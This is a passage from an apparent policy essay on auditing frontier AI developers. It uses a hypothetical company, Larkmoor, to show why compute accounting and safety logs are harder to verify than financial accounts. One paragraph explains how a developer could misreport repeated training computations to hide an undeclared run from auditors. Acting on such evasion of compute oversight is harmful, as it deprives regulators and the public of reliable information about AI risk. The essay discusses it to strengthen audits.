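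The contractor or the venture may object to opening its records once an auditor has found it. The venture's other owners might compete with Larkmoor and not want outsiders to see their methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. Companies considering buying a competitor already use "clean teams" to inspect its secrets without passing them to the people who set prices or plan products. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit working with outside specialists, which makes it easier to give each person only the information they need.

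Some partners would still refuse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason. Larkmoor's auditor should consider who refused. If the contractor won't cooperate, Larkmoor can still log its order, its payment and the delivery of the weights, and mark the rest of the entry as missing. The auditor could then report that 5.0 × 10^26 operations have full records and another 0.4 × 10^26 do not, instead of accepting a total of 5.4 × 10^26.

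Larkmoor may also have too little bargaining power to get access rights in its contract with a large cloud company. A legal requirement would help because the cloud company could not avoid it by choosing a less demanding customer.

### Why a safety log is harder to check than accounts

Accountants use double entry, recording every transaction in at least two places. If a company borrows $10m, its cash and its debts both rise by $10m, and the books don't balance if someone enters only one of them. Double entry can't reveal a transaction that is missing entirely, so Enron's accounts still balanced without Chewco's debt.

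The nearest equivalent for AI is compute accounting, which compares a developer's total computing with the uses it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the ideal as declared uses that add up to 100% of the total. Suppose Larkmoor's own machines performed 4.5 × 10^26 operations, and its log shows 3.0 × 10^26 for training, 1.3 × 10^26 for answering users and 0.2 × 10^26 for tests. The figures match, but they leave out the venture's 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which ran on other machines. The auditor has to decide which machines fall inside the boundary before the comparison can show that anything is missing.

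The comparison is imprecise even on Larkmoor's own machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that training and other AI work use the same basic arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart at the chip level. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. If Larkmoor claimed that 10% of its 3.0 × 10^26 training operations were repeats but skipped them, it could use 0.3 × 10^26 operations for an undeclared run.

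Special hardware might eventually make these counts more reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor that attaches a verifiable "receipt" to each intermediate result in a training run. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the operations. If the cloud partner's machines had the same hardware, the auditor could use the receipts to separate Larkmoor's original training from the partner's later work and count each once. For now, an auditor has to rely on ordinary usage records.

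Outside confirmation is also less reliable for safety logs than for loans. A bank that confirms a loan has its own auditors and regulators, but a small contractor may have only the files it chose to save, and nobody may have audited them.

Training runs can at least be compared by their number of operations, but risk has no common unit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outsiders may be able to verify training compute, but that it has limited power to predict risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people use a model. The contractor's 0.4 × 10^26 operations might have produced a specialised biology model more dangerous than anything the parent trained. A log covering 90% of Larkmoor's computing could cover more than 90% of the risk, or much less.

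Unlike debts, risks can combine in ways that addition would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a highly capable AI agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that does. Each may be fairly safe alone, but a developer that uses them together could create a serious danger. If the parent trained the agent and the venture trained the biology model, a majority-ownership log would show only the agent. An auditor therefore needs a list of the models inside and outside the boundary, as well as the percentage of computing covered.

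Executives are also more personally accountable for accounts than for safety logs. The chief executive and finance chief of a US public company must certify its accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Under California's and New York's AI laws, the fines fall on the developer. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal AI systems as one possible penalty. An executive's certificate for a safety log should name the organisations the log covers and the boundary rule Larkmoor used. Otherwise an executive could truthfully certify the parent-only log.

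Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues use Enron to warn about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That will be hard to avoid here, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier. A specialist auditor that upset Larkmoor by insisting on the venture's records could risk losing a tenth to a fifth of its potential US clients.
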